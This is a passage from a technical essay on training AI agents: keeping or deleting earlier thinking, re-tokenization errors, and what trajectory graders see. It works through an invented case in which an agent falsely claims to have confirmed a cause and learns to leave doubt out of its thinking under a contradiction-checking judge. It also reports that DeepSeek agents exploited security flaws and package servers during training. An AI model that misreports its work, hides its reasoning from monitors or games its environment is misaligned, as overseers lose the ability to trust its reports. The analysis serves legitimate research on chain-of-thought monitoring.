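With retention, the tree is a single line, the same as the 3,250-token sequence above. With deletion, the merged tree has only 250 more tokens, because each of the three tool calls appears twice, once after its thinking and once without it. Retention therefore saves little training compute if the trainer can merge samples.

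MiniMax reports speedups of up to 40 times. This is plausible for long tasks. If a task has 80 steps of equal length and everything stays in context, separate samples would contain about 40 times as many tokens as the merged sequence. Typical gains seem to be smaller. *Tree Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports average speedups of 6.2 to 6.3 times on coding trajectories whose earlier thinking had been dropped, close to the limit of 6.5 set by the amount of shared text. *HARTS* (Meng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 4.77 to 10.45 times on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. *psRL* (2026) reports 1.2 to 5.2 times across four kinds of agent task.

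Not every trainer can do this. Tree-structured training needs special attention masks and other software changes, and some developers take shortcuts. Wang and colleagues describe training on only the longest branch of the tree as common practice. In the login example, the longest branch is the sample for step 4, which contains only 100 of the 1,000 thinking tokens. The other 900 would get no update of their own because the trainer discards the samples that contain them. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on every branch, it scored 28.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, compared with 20.9 when they used only the longest branch. This was one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that the discarded steps contained a useful training signal.

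Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends a similar shortcut for agents that edit their own history by deleting thinking or summarising old messages. The trainer treats everything up to the last edit as a prompt and trains only on what follows. Deleting thinking after every step would leave only 250 of the 1,400 tokens in the login example to train on. The article's reason is that editing the history leaves the training objective undefined, but this overstates the problem. The policy gradient requires the trainer to evaluate each completion in the context that produced it, but doesn't require each context to extend the one before. The objective is a problem only for a trainer that requires a single sequence per attempt.

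### Training on text the model never sampled

Harnesses usually exchange text with a model, while the trainer works with numerical token IDs. Converting between the two can change the record of what the model wrote. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies several ways this can happen. A model may write "having" as the tokens "h" and "aving", but converting the text back into tokens may produce "hav" and "ing". A chat template may format a message differently once another message follows it, and one Qwen template can drop the marker that opened an earlier stretch of thinking. Software that extracts tool calls may also repair their syntax or change their spacing.

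If the trainer uses the rebuilt version, it adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes this as an update on "a trajectory that never occurred".

Deleted thinking can cause a related error. Suppose the harness deletes thinking after every step, but the trainer joins everything into one 3,250-token sequence. The model wrote its final message from a context of 2,100 tokens, and the trainer evaluates that message in a context of 3,000. Algorithms such as GRPO multiply each token's advantage by an importance ratio,

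w = π_θ(token | context) / π_old(token | context),

where π_old is the model that made the attempt. The ratio corrects for changes in the weights since then, and the algorithm limits its effect so that no single update goes too far. If the two contexts differ, the ratio also picks up the difference between them. *RTPO* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability in agent training, because software often shortens or summarises the context during an attempt and then restores the full history for training.

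To avoid altering tokens, Hugging Face saves the IDs that the model sampled instead of recreating them from text. The software still decodes the output to find tool calls, but it doesn't feed the decoded text back to the model. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier text unchanged. Hugging Face tested the chat templates of 19 families of open-weight models, and 18 met this condition. The exception was Qwen3, whose template drops an empty thinking block when a tool result arrives, and a one-line change fixes it. The test does not cover new user messages, which cause many templates to delete earlier thinking.

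Saved tokens can also introduce an error. If the model read "hav" and "ing" at step 2, a trainer that puts back "h" and "aving" evaluates step 2 in a context the model did not have. He and colleagues therefore join two steps only if their token IDs match exactly, and otherwise start a new sample. In their coding runs, 36% of attempts remained a single sample, and the average attempt produced 2.4 samples.

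Splitting an attempt into several training samples can change how strongly the reward acts on its thinking. Each sample usually inherits the reward of the whole attempt. Suppose one attempt succeeds and becomes three samples, while another fails and remains one. The average reward is 0.5 if the trainer counts attempts and 0.75 if it counts samples, so each successful sample's reward is 0.5 above average in the first case but only 0.25 above in the second, for the same behavior. He and colleagues recommend counting attempts, but existing training systems differ.

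Response length can also change how much each thinking token counts, because standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. If a trainer applied that rule separately to the four samples of the login example, a thinking token from step 3 would count 1.8 times as much as one from step 1, because the model wrote 250 tokens at step 3 and 450 at step 1. MiniMax's objective avoids this by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group of attempts.

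Researchers disagree about how much damage altered tokens do. *AT²PO* (2026) attributes unstable training of a Qwen3-4B search agent mainly to re-tokenization, and reports that training became stable once the software kept the original token IDs. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) found that converting tokens to text and back changed up to 5.2% of attempts at arithmetic and school mathematics, but never more than 0.08% of tokens.

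They also deliberately altered tokens to test how sensitive training is. Splitting about one token in 25 changed a single update roughly 0.56 times as much as using a different batch of attempts would have. The effect on the trained model was less clear. The version trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 paired runs. The average difference in accuracy was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95% interval, from −1.2 to 3.8, included zero.

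Agents may face larger errors than these. Dong and Qin studied changes that leave the text intact, but chat templates and tool-call software often alter it. In the few cases they constructed, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. They did not measure how such changes affect training.

### What determines the size of the effects

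The policy gradient shows how reward can reach a thought, but not how much the thought will change. In the example of the judge who preferred confident messages, the gap of 0.25 between attempts with and without doubt came entirely from the assumed numbers. In a real training run, the gap would depend on the grader's preferences and on how often the agent's doubts altered its final message. The change in the thought would also depend on the number of updates and the algorithm's limits on each one.

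The equations also cannot rank direct and indirect pressure by strength. A grader that reads the thinking can penalise a thought that has no effect on behaviour, whereas an output-only grader can affect such a thought only through shared weights. But a small, occasional penalty on the thinking might change it less than a large reward for outputs that happen to follow one style of reasoning. The effect of shared weights is even harder to calculate, because it depends on how much the network uses the same internal mechanisms for thinking and for output. In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues listed as an open question which kinds and amounts of pressure a developer can apply without making the chain of thought much harder to monitor.

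The benefit of retention is uncertain for a similar reason. Keeping r_1 in the context lets it influence the final message, but a model may make little use of its earlier thinking, or may reach the same conclusions again from the tool calls and results.

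## Experiments that keep or delete earlier thinking

Researchers have tested whether agents complete more tasks when their earlier thinking is kept than when it is deleted. In most of these experiments, keeping it helps, but the gains vary widely, partly because the experiments treat training differently. The experiments measure task success, so they don't show whether keeping earlier thinking makes an agent's thinking easier or harder to monitor.

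### How training affects the comparison

An agent may be trained under one retention rule and used under another. Let S(K, D) be the success rate of a model whose earlier thinking is kept (K) in training but deleted (D) in the test. S(K, K), S(D, D) and S(D, K) are defined the same way, with the training rule first.

The cheapest experiment takes a model trained to keep its thinking and deletes the thinking only at test time. The measured loss has two parts:

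S(K, K) − S(K, D) = [S(K, K) − S(D, D)] + [S(D, D) − S(K, D)].

The first bracket compares two models that each work under the rule they learned, so it measures the benefit of retention to a developer who can choose the rule before training. The second bracket measures the loss caused by a mismatch between training and use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained to keep its thinking succeeds at 70% of tasks when its earlier thinking is kept and 60% when it is deleted, while a model trained under deletion succeeds at 67%. The experiment would show a loss of 10 points, of which 3 (70 − 67) come from the value of earlier thinking and 7 (67 − 60) from the mismatch.

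A mismatch between training and testing probably hurts performance. A model trained with retention may rely on notes in its earlier thinking, such as the backup plan in the login example, and these disappear if the test harness deletes the thinking. The model's context then also contains tool calls with no thinking before them, which never occurred in training.

Training a separate model under each rule avoids this problem, but it takes two training runs, and the resulting models may also differ by chance.

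Researchers can also take a finished model and change its chat template, so that the template keeps thinking it would normally delete. If the model learned under deletion, the mismatch now counts against retention:

S(D, K) − S(D, D) = [S(K, K) − S(D, D)] − [S(K, K) − S(D, K)].

The measured gain then understates what retention could offer a model trained to use it.

### Deleting thinking from MiniMax-M2

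MiniMax built its M2 models to keep their earlier thinking in context. In an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect, it deleted the thinking from all earlier steps before each call to the model. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports consistent gains from keeping the thinking but gives no scores. MiniMax (2025) had published some scores in a blog post a week after releasing the original M2.

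| Benchmark | Kind of task | Thinking kept | Thinking deleted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| τ²-bench | Customer service with simulated users | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant with tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Search | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

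The post gives neither the number of runs nor a margin of error. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is 11 of its 500 problems, so chance could account for much of it. Chance is less likely to explain the gaps on τ²-bench and BrowseComp.

In its later report, MiniMax describes the gains as particularly large in deep search and software engineering. The earlier figures also show a particularly large gain in search, but the gain in software engineering was the smallest of the five. MiniMax may have run the later test on a newer model or on other coding benchmarks.

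MiniMax wrote the post because many applications were losing M2's thinking, often by using OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, which could not pass reasoning back to the model. The whole drop matters to developers of these applications, whatever its cause. But the drop on τ²-bench might have been much smaller than 23 points if M2 had been trained to work without its old thinking. MiniMax did not publish results for a model trained that way.

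### Small models trained with their thinking in context

*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rules on mathematics and science questions, with a Python interpreter as the tool. The researchers fine-tuned small Qwen models on worked examples with thinking at every step, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for each step. One version of the agent kept its thinking from earlier steps, and the other kept only what the tool had returned.

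Keeping the thinking raised scores on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. The other gains are given as percentages of the lower score: 11.6% on AMC 2023, 11.2% on GPQA-Diamond, 9.0% on AIME 2024 and 3.2% on MATH500. The trained models scored between 70% and 85% on MATH500, so the 3.2% gain there is between two and three percentage points.

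The AIME result is weaker evidence than it appears. The score averages eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so the improvement is about 10 more correct answers in 240 attempts. The gains on all seven benchmarks together are stronger evidence than the gain on any single one.

He, Ding and colleagues do not specify which of their models they used for this comparison, or whether they trained a separate model without earlier thinking in its context. The training they describe always keeps earlier thinking in the context. If they only deleted it from the same model at test time, their gains also include any drop in performance caused by the mismatch between training and test contexts. They attribute the improvement to constraints and partial conclusions that stay available, but they did not test that explanation separately.

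Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoForge*, avoided the mismatch by modifying both the training and the inference software to preserve all thinking. They trained a Qwen3 model on simulated tasks in which the agent calls tools and also questions a simulated user. Qwen3 normally discards earlier thinking whenever a new user message arrives, so the agent would have lost its analysis and plans in the middle of the task each time the user answered.

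The main results of *AutoForge* cannot show how much retaining earlier thinking contributed to the model's score. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the trained model scored 76.3%, compared with 26.3% for a Qwen3 thinking model of the same size. But the researchers had also trained it in synthetic environments with a new algorithm and excluded attempts that failed because the simulated user made a mistake. Any of these changes could have raised the score.

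### Changing the template of a finished model

In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested keeping earlier thinking in context without training a model for it. They used the multi-turn part of BFCL, a function-calling benchmark in which a user makes several requests in one conversation. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both improved by about 3 to 5% when the chat template kept thinking from earlier in the conversation. The researchers summarize the gain for reasoning models as about 2 to 5%, and they name no Qwen model that didn't improve.

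Qwen3's template deletes thinking when the user writes again, so keeping it probably put these models in an unfamiliar format. They improved anyway, which suggests that old thinking is somewhat useful even to a model that has not learned to rely on it. The gain is much smaller than MiniMax's 23 points on τ²-bench, which also combines tool calls with user messages. A training mismatch would produce this difference by overstating the benefit of keeping thinking for M2 and understating it for Qwen3. But the models and benchmarks also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

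Liu and colleagues also found that multi-turn scores on the same benchmark deviated by up to about 3% over ten random seeds, so a single run could hide or exaggerate the effect of retention. They averaged three seeds to reduce this noise. The layout of the history affected scores more than retention did. Packing the whole conversation into one user message, instead of using the model's normal message format, lowered scores by 6 to 8% even though the information was the same. For Qwen3-4B, adding a few instructions to the system prompt helped at least as much as reinforcement learning typically does. Researchers who change the prompt or layout along with the retention rule could easily credit the wrong change for a difference in scores.

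### Conversations in which retention did not help

*Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. The study had Qwen3.8-Flash pursue goals in conversation with a simulated partner. In the ordinary format, the model thinks before each reply, and the software leaves that thinking out of later requests. A second format kept the thinking. A third also kept all of it, but the model made each remark through a tool call and received the partner's answer as a tool result. The study did not train the model for any of these formats.

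| Task and measure | Conversation, thinking deleted | Conversation, thinking kept | Tool calls, thinking kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Social situations: goal score | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support: overall score, from 0 to 4 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Persuasion: average donation, up to $2 | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Price negotiation: buyer's margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The margin is 1 if the buyer gets their target price and 0 if the price is halfway between the buyer's and the seller's targets.

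In ordinary conversation, keeping the thinking lowered the averages for social situations, donations and emotional support, and raised the average for negotiation. Only the changes in emotional support and negotiation are larger than the variation between repeated runs. Keeping the thinking therefore seems to have helped with haggling, where an earlier plan about price stays relevant, and to have slightly hurt the model's performance when it was comforting someone.

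The tool format did best on all four tasks. The modified conversation also kept the thinking, so keeping it cannot alone explain the tool format's lead. Training may be part of the explanation. Developers train agents on long chains of tool calls, so a model may have learned to use its earlier thinking in that format but not in conversation. Chen and colleagues did not run the tool format with the thinking deleted, so their results don't show how much keeping it contributed to those scores. They also could not repeat the conversation test on their other model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, because it keeps earlier thinking only when it is calling tools.

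Anthropic states in its documentation for Claude that keeping thinking blocks does not harm performance, but gives no figures. This claim is weaker than MiniMax's, since it would be true even if retention made no difference. It may well hold for Claude, but the emotional support scores suggest that it doesn't hold for every model in every format.

### Why deletion can cost little

An agent that loses a thought can often recover what it needs from the remaining text. In a worked example in *DeepTool* about the weight of a pizza, the model first works out the answer, 9/5 of a pound, and writes a program to check it, but a misspelled import command makes the program fail. At the next step, the model refers to its previous analysis, repeats 9/5 and fixes the spelling. The figure also appears in a comment in the failed program, so the model could still have read it there if the harness had deleted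 only the thinking.

An agent that cannot read its earlier thinking can also redo the reasoning. Chen and colleagues counted how often four-word phrases from the model's earlier thinking reappeared in its later thinking. In ordinary conversation, the model reused phrases more often when it could not read its earlier thinking, which is consistent with it working out the same points twice. This repetition uses tokens, but it may protect the result. Keeping earlier thinking shortened the thinking before each reply in social situations and emotional support, but lengthened it in persuasion and negotiation.

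A developer has to weigh these modest benefits against the space that old thinking occupies. Liu and colleagues note that thinking can take up most of the context in a long interaction. In the comparisons above, the agent without old thinking did not get extra steps for the space it saved. On a task long enough to fill the context, those steps might help more than the old thinking does.

In long searches, MiniMax itself deletes far more than thinking. When it tested M2.7 on BrowseComp and two other search benchmarks, its software dropped all of the model's replies and all tool results once they filled 30% of the maximum context, so that the search could continue. M2.7 scored 77.8 on BrowseComp under this rule, compared with 44.0 for the original M2 in the retention test. M2.7 is a stronger model, so the difference doesn't measure the rule's effect, but M2.7's score shows that an agent can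 search well despite periodically losing all its earlier thinking.

### How much to think between calls

Thinking at each step appears to matter more than keeping earlier thinking in context. He, Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-7B on examples with no thinking between tool calls. It scored 14.2% on AIME 2025, while the version fine-tuned to think at every step scored 25.8%. This 11.6-point gap is nearly three times the 4.2-point difference they found between keeping and deleting earlier thinking on the same competition.

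They then varied how many tokens the agent could use for thinking at each step. Accuracy rose with the limit and then levelled off, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. With a very low limit, the agent could do worse than the version that never thought, because its reasoning was shallow or broke off before reaching a conclusion.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, examined how agents divide effort between thinking and calling tools. They trained models with several versions of GRPO, mostly on mathematics, science and coding problems, with a code interpreter available. The strongest agents thought longer before each call and made fewer calls than weaker agents, and more of their calls succeeded (over 70%). This is a correlation, and the models differed in other ways. Longer thinking may have produced better calls, or abler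 models may have needed fewer of them.

A model can also think so much that it stops using tools. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which already reasoned at length, its tool calls fell to almost none during training, even though the reward included a bonus for each call. Fine-tuning it first on examples of tool use prevented this, but the resulting agent still did no better than one trained from an ordinary instruction-following model, because it had to unlearn some of its long reasoning while it learned to use the tool.

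The best amount of thinking may also differ from step to step. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Think?*, measured how long a thought remains useful. They took successful attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at simulated science tasks and online shopping, kept the thinking up to a chosen step and removed all thinking after it. They had the model generate each later action four times and counted how often it matched the original. Some thoughts supported only the next action, while others supported several.

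Generating actions repeatedly is slow, so the researchers developed a cheaper test based on probabilities. Let ℓ_j be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the original action at step j. They remove the thought at step t only if

ℓ_j(with the thought) − ℓ_j(without it) ≤ ε for every j ≥ t,

where ε is a small threshold. A thought that passes this test has little effect on the action that follows it or on any later action in the attempt. The test goes through the steps in order, starting from the second, so the first thought always stays.

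Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the model on attempts from which they had removed such thoughts, then continued with reinforcement learning, running the test on each new successful attempt. They set the loss mask to 0 for removable thoughts so that the reward would not reinforce them, and added a term that trained the model to stop thinking immediately at those steps. The table compares this method with standard fine-tuning and GRPO.

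| Benchmark | Success, standard | Success, adaptive | Thinking tokens per attempt, standard | Thinking tokens per attempt, adaptive | Steps with no thinking, adaptive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ScienceWorld (science tasks) | 74.55% | 73.28% | 2,073 | 1,403 | 70% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 52.00% | 53.40% | 2,702 | 535 | 56% |
| AppWorld (using apps) | 65.30% | 65.13% | 3,545 | 1,900 | 52% |
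| DeepSearch (answering questions by search) | 35.75% | 35.00% | 2,163 | 822 | 6% |

Success rates changed by at most 1.4 percentage points, while thinking fell by 32% to 80%. On DeepSearch, the agent still thought at nearly every step and saved tokens mainly by thinking more briefly. Cutting thinking further lowered success on some tasks. Without the loss mask, thinking on WebShop fell to 124 tokens per attempt and success dropped to 46.0%, although on ScienceWorld the agent reached 72.95% success with only 609 tokens.

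These results are stronger evidence against frequent thinking than against retention. The adaptive agent skips a new thought when an old one still covers the situation, which it can do because the old thought remains in its context. If the harness deleted thinking after every step, the agent would have no reasoning to work from whenever it skipped a thought. Retention may therefore be more useful to an agent that thinks selectively than to one that thinks at every step, though Cheng and colleagues did not test their agent under deletion. They also did not study monitoring, where skipped thinking is a drawback because a monitor would have no thinking to read at 70% of the agent's steps on ScienceWorld.

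## What graders of agent trajectories are shown, according to published training methods

Response-only grading of a single prompt requires splitting the model's output once, at the marker between the chain of thought and the response. The grader then receives the prompt and the same response the user reads.

An agent thinks before each action, so its reasoning can't be removed from the trajectory with a single cut. Even if a program removes every thinking block, some reasoning may remain, because an agent can also reason in unmarked text. At step 2 of the login example, the agent could add a code comment noting that early session expiry is only a possible cause. It could also keep notes in a file, or write its thoughts in the arguments of a tool call, as Claude did with Anthropic's "think" tool. A grader that reads tool calls would receive all of this.

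Even without tools, a single cut can't always separate a model's thinking from its answer. In *Interleaved Reasoning for Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between thinking and partial answers within one response. Given a question that requires several facts, the model thinks, states the first fact, thinks again and states the next. Removing the thinking leaves a series of statements meant for the user, each of which a grader can score.

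### Five grader views

The table applies five possible grader views to the login example, in which the agent falsely tells the user that it has confirmed a cause.

| Grader view | Input in the login example | Tokens | Can the grader catch the overstatement? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Final state only | The edited code, which passes the test | None from the trajectory | No |
| Prompt and final message | The request and the agent's report | 650 | No |
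| Actions and results | Everything except the thinking | 2,250 | Yes, from the order of events |
| Full trajectory | Everything | 3,250 | Yes, from the order of events or the doubt at step 3 |
| Separate steps | One step at a time, with or without earlier steps | 250 to 3,250 at step 4 | Only if the grader of step 4 can read earlier steps |

A grader that runs tests on the final code rewards a working fix regardless of what the agent tells the user. Running the login test many times could reveal an intermittent failure, but not a false statement about what the agent had confirmed.

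Response-only grading of an agent shows the judge only the prompt and the final message, which leaves out far more than it does for a reply to a single prompt. In the login example, it leaves out 71% of the text that isn't thinking. The judge reads a fluent claim that the agent confirmed the cause but sees no evidence to check it against.

The other three views allow trajectory-level grading. A judge that reads only the actions and results can see that the agent edited the file before first running the test, so nothing showed that the original code failed. It cannot tell whether the agent knew this. A judge that reads the full trajectory can also see the agent acknowledge that the cause was unconfirmed, and can therefore distinguish a careless mistake from a knowing overstatement.

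Scoring steps separately can hide the overstatement. Step 3 might score well, since the doubt is accurate and running the test is sensible. Step 4 contains the overstatement, but a grader that reads only that step's 250 tokens can't tell that the check is missing.

### Two lessons from one penalty

If a developer penalises the overstatement, the agent can avoid the penalty by reporting its uncertainty to the user. If the judge relies on the thinking to find the overstatement, the agent can also avoid the penalty by leaving its doubt out of the thinking.

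An example with invented numbers shows how the judge's rule affects which lesson the agent learns. The agent writes down the doubt in half of its attempts. As in the earlier calculation, it admits uncertainty to the user in 60% of those attempts and 10% of the others. It never runs the test before the edit, so every claim of a confirmed cause is unsupported. One judge reads the actions and results and rejects every attempt that makes such a claim. Another judge compares the thinking with the final message and rejects an attempt only if the two contradict. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the accepted attempts, and the model reproduces the proportions in them.

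| Behaviour | Before training | After rejecting unsupported claims | After rejecting contradictions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writes down the doubt | 50% | 86% | 37.5% |
| Admits uncertainty to the user | 35% | 100% | 44% |

Out of 100 attempts, the first judge accepts the 35 with honest messages, and in 30 of these the agent had written down its doubt. The second judge accepts 80: the same 30, and all 50 in which the agent wrote down no doubt, so its message could not contradict one. In 45 of those 50, the message still misleads the user. Training with the second judge therefore makes the agent somewhat more honest with the user, but also makes its thinking less informative.

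A judge that reads the full trajectory could apply either rule, but without the thinking it can apply only the first. The agent then gains nothing by merely leaving out the doubt.

### Graders that score the result

Many published methods base the main reward on the end result. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* grades bug fixes with tests taken from real code changes on GitHub. Some tests must fail on the original code and pass after the fix. Others must pass both before and after, which shows that the fix broke nothing else. The people or programs that prepared the task have already made the check that the agent in the login example skipped. But the tests grade only the code, so the agent's claim to have confirmed the cause doesn't affect the score.

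Tests can't cover everything that matters in a newly built application, so MiniMax uses another agent as the verifier. The verifier starts the application, checks that it loads, tries its buttons and forms through an automated browser, and judges the layout and colours. It has to give evidence for each pass or fail. MiniMax uses the overall pass rate to select attempts for fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning begins.

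*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes a system in which agents build much of the training material. Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a way of verifying the result. For coding tasks, one agent chooses what to test, another builds the environment, and several others attempt the task. An inspection agent then judges the task by reviewing their trajectories for factual errors, mismatches between the description and the tests, and loopholes that a model could exploit. A separate repair agent fixes any faults the inspection agent finds.

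DeepSeek frequently saw agents try to exploit their environments during reinforcement learning. Some used recently disclosed security flaws, and some obtained answers from the servers that supply software packages. A grader that only ran the tests would give such an answer full marks if it passed, because the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. DeepSeek tries to prevent these exploits with security profiles and network restrictions. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure.

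Other methods evaluate the final answer or report. *AlphaApollo* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained models to solve competition mathematics with tools in at most four steps. In the paper's formula, the reward depends on the answer at the last step, and the algorithm applies the resulting advantage to every token the model wrote, including its thinking. The paper's diagram, however, shows a reward at each step, which the trainer sums over the attempt. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across seven benchmarks rose from 8.77% with tools but no training to 20.35% after the most effective training.

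*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an agent that searches several sources, compares the evidence and writes a long report. A judge then scores the report against a list of criteria, and a fixed rule converts the scores into a reward. Because the report is what the judge evaluates, the judge can miss an unsupported claim unless the criteria or the report itself reveals the lack of support.

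A judge can also misread a result. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to take several actions in parallel, compares its judge with human labels on 100 trajectories. The judge agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on usefulness. A smaller judge had the same agreement rate on quality but only 76% on faithfulness. If these rates carried over to training, the larger judge would be wrong about faithfulness in about one attempt in six.

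Moonshot, another Chinese developer, adds rewards for how an agent organises its work. Its Kimi K2.5 model can act as an orchestrator that divides a task among other agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of such methods, the orchestrator's reward is

r_orch = r_perf + λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish,

where r_perf depends on the task's outcome, r_parallel on the time saved compared with working in sequence, and r_finish on whether all the other agents finish their parts. Moonshot gradually reduces λ_1 and λ_2 to zero. Early in training, the extra rewards encourage the model to try parallel work, and removing them later means that it gains nothing from starting unnecessary agents. The formula leaves open what the grader behind r_perf reads.

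### Graders that check the work along the way

A grader can score individual steps without scoring the thoughts in them. For *DeepTool*, He and colleagues took expert trajectories with thinking at every step and compared the model's actions with the expert's. The reward at step t is

r_t = F(r̂_t, a_t) · S(a_t, a_t*),

where F is 1 if the thinking r̂_t and the action a_t follow the required format and 0 otherwise, and S is the similarity between the model's action and the expert's action a_t*. To calculate S, a program finds the stretches of text that the two actions share, doubles their total length and divides by the combined length of both actions. If the actions are 50 and 60 characters long and share 45 characters, S is 90/110, or about 0.82.

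He et al. deliberately left the content of the thinking out of the score so that the model could try different lines of reasoning that lead to the right action. During training, every step also starts from the expert's history, so the model's own thought at step 2 never enters the context for step 3. That thought can affect the reward only through its format and the action that immediately follows, even though the finished agent keeps its thinking in context.

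Comparing actions with a reference works well when there is only one good next action. In the login task, suppose the expert opens the session file first, while the model first runs the test to check that it fails. The model would get a low score for running the test, even though doing so could have made its final report accurate.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH500 and from 20.4% to 28.6% on HMMT, a harder mathematics competition. But its score on AMC 2023 fell from 68.1% to 64.0%, and Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 35.0% to 30.0%. These figures compare each model before and after reinforcement learning, so they do not show whether step rewards worked better than a reward for the final answer would have.

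Xie and colleagues also score only the format of the thinking. Their reward has three parts:

r = r_format + r_final + r_intermediate.

The last part rewards correct partial answers, which the grader checks against known solutions. When this reward applied throughout training, models often prioritized correct partial answers over a correct final answer. It is therefore given only when the final answer is correct, the format is valid, and accuracy on the current batch has not dropped by more than a small margin since the previous batch. With this design, accuracy was up to 19.3% higher than with thinking once and then answering, and the first useful answer appeared more than 80% earlier in the response. The models had 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and used no tools.

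*Clearing the FoG* (2026) trains an agent that searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. It rewards each step for the evidence that step retrieves and adds the reward for the whole attempt. If the login agent received 1 for its fix and 0.2 for opening the right file at step 1, the returns for its four steps would be 1.2, 1, 1 and 1. If the grader instead gave the extra 0.2 at the end and credited only the last step, the returns would be 1, 1, 1 and 1.2, and opening the file would receive no more credit than the edit or the test run.

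*Clearing the FoG* gives each evidence reward only to the step that earned it. MiniMax instead credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, so a reward at step 3 also reinforces the thinking at steps 1 and 2. That makes sense if the earlier thinking helped produce the later success, but it also reinforces earlier thinking that didn't contribute.

When MiniMax collects examples of web research, it accepts an attempt only if the answer is based on evidence the agent retrieved rather than on what the model recalled. A grader has to read at least the tool results to tell the difference. In the login example, the same standard would require test output showing the original failure before the agent could call the cause confirmed.

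### Graders that use the thinking

MiniMax's process reward appears to depend partly on the content of the thinking. The full reward at step t is

r_t = α · r_process + β · r_speed + r_perf,

where r_perf measures success at the task and r_speed compares the time taken with a reference time. The process reward penalises mixing languages and making errors in the format of tool calls, and it rewards "well-structured intermediate reasoning steps". To reward well-structured reasoning, a grader needs access to the reasoning. MiniMax doesn't specify whether that grader is a program or a model, or what counts as well structured. A program that checks for headings would put very different pressure on a thought from a judge that assesses its logic.

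MiniMax also evaluates reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. For office tasks whose results a program can't check, it compares attempts by their reasoning and actions as well as the finished document. It also scores the reasoning in its mathematics, science and programming examples against a set of criteria before adding them to the training data. The model then learns to imitate the reasoning that scored well. Hiding the reasoning from graders during reinforcement learning would not undo this earlier selection.

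The most explicit example is *Think with Extra-Image* (2026), a small specialist project that trains an agent to mark out farmland in satellite images. The paper prints the judge's full instructions, which have slots for the question, the model's thinking and its final answer. The judge, a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B, checks whether the thinking addresses the problem, agrees with the answer, and is coherent in wording and logic. An attempt that passes all three checks gets a score of 1, which the trainer combines with rewards for the answer and the format.

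This judge applies the contradiction rule from the login calculation. If an agent expressed doubt in its thinking but certainty in its answer, it could remove the contradiction by making the answer more cautious or the thinking more confident. The judge's instructions have no slot for tool results, so it would have little evidence to distinguish between the two.

DeepSeek's method for controlling the length of reasoning uses one number from the thinking. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the trainer sets a requested effort level b between 1 and 100 and adds this penalty to the reward:

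r_length = −min{C, k(b) · ℓ / L}.

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length, and C is the largest possible deduction. The factor k(b) shrinks exponentially as the requested effort rises. Suppose, with invented constants, that the 1,000 thinking tokens in the login example reduce the reward by 0.1. Leaving out the 200 tokens of doubt would then reduce the deduction by 0.02. The penalty is the same for any 200 tokens, so the model has an incentive to drop whatever contributes least to the rest of the reward. If only tests determine that reward, a doubt that doesn't change the code is a likely candidate for removal. The penalty directly pushes the model to think in fewer tokens, even though the grader never reads the thinking.

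DeepSeek's previous report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is less clear about what the grader sees. DeepSeek uses programs and test cases where it can, and a generative reward model, which writes out an evaluation, for tasks that are harder to check. The model being trained is also the evaluator, and reinforcement learning improves it in both roles. The report says the evaluator assesses "policy trajectories" guided by written criteria, but does not specify whether these trajectories include the model's thinking. It does specify that the model can later read all of its own thinking in conversations with tool calls, but only the current turn's thinking in ordinary ones.

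*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another large Chinese model, describes several kinds of grader. For mathematics, science, programming and reasoning with tools, judge models or other evaluation systems pass or fail each attempt. For general conversation, the developers combine fixed rules with two types of reward model. One type gives consistent scores but is easier for the policy to exploit through superficial patterns. The other writes evaluations that are harder to exploit but vary more. For agents, each trajectory receives one reward. In describing these rewards, the report does not state whether the judges receive the thinking.

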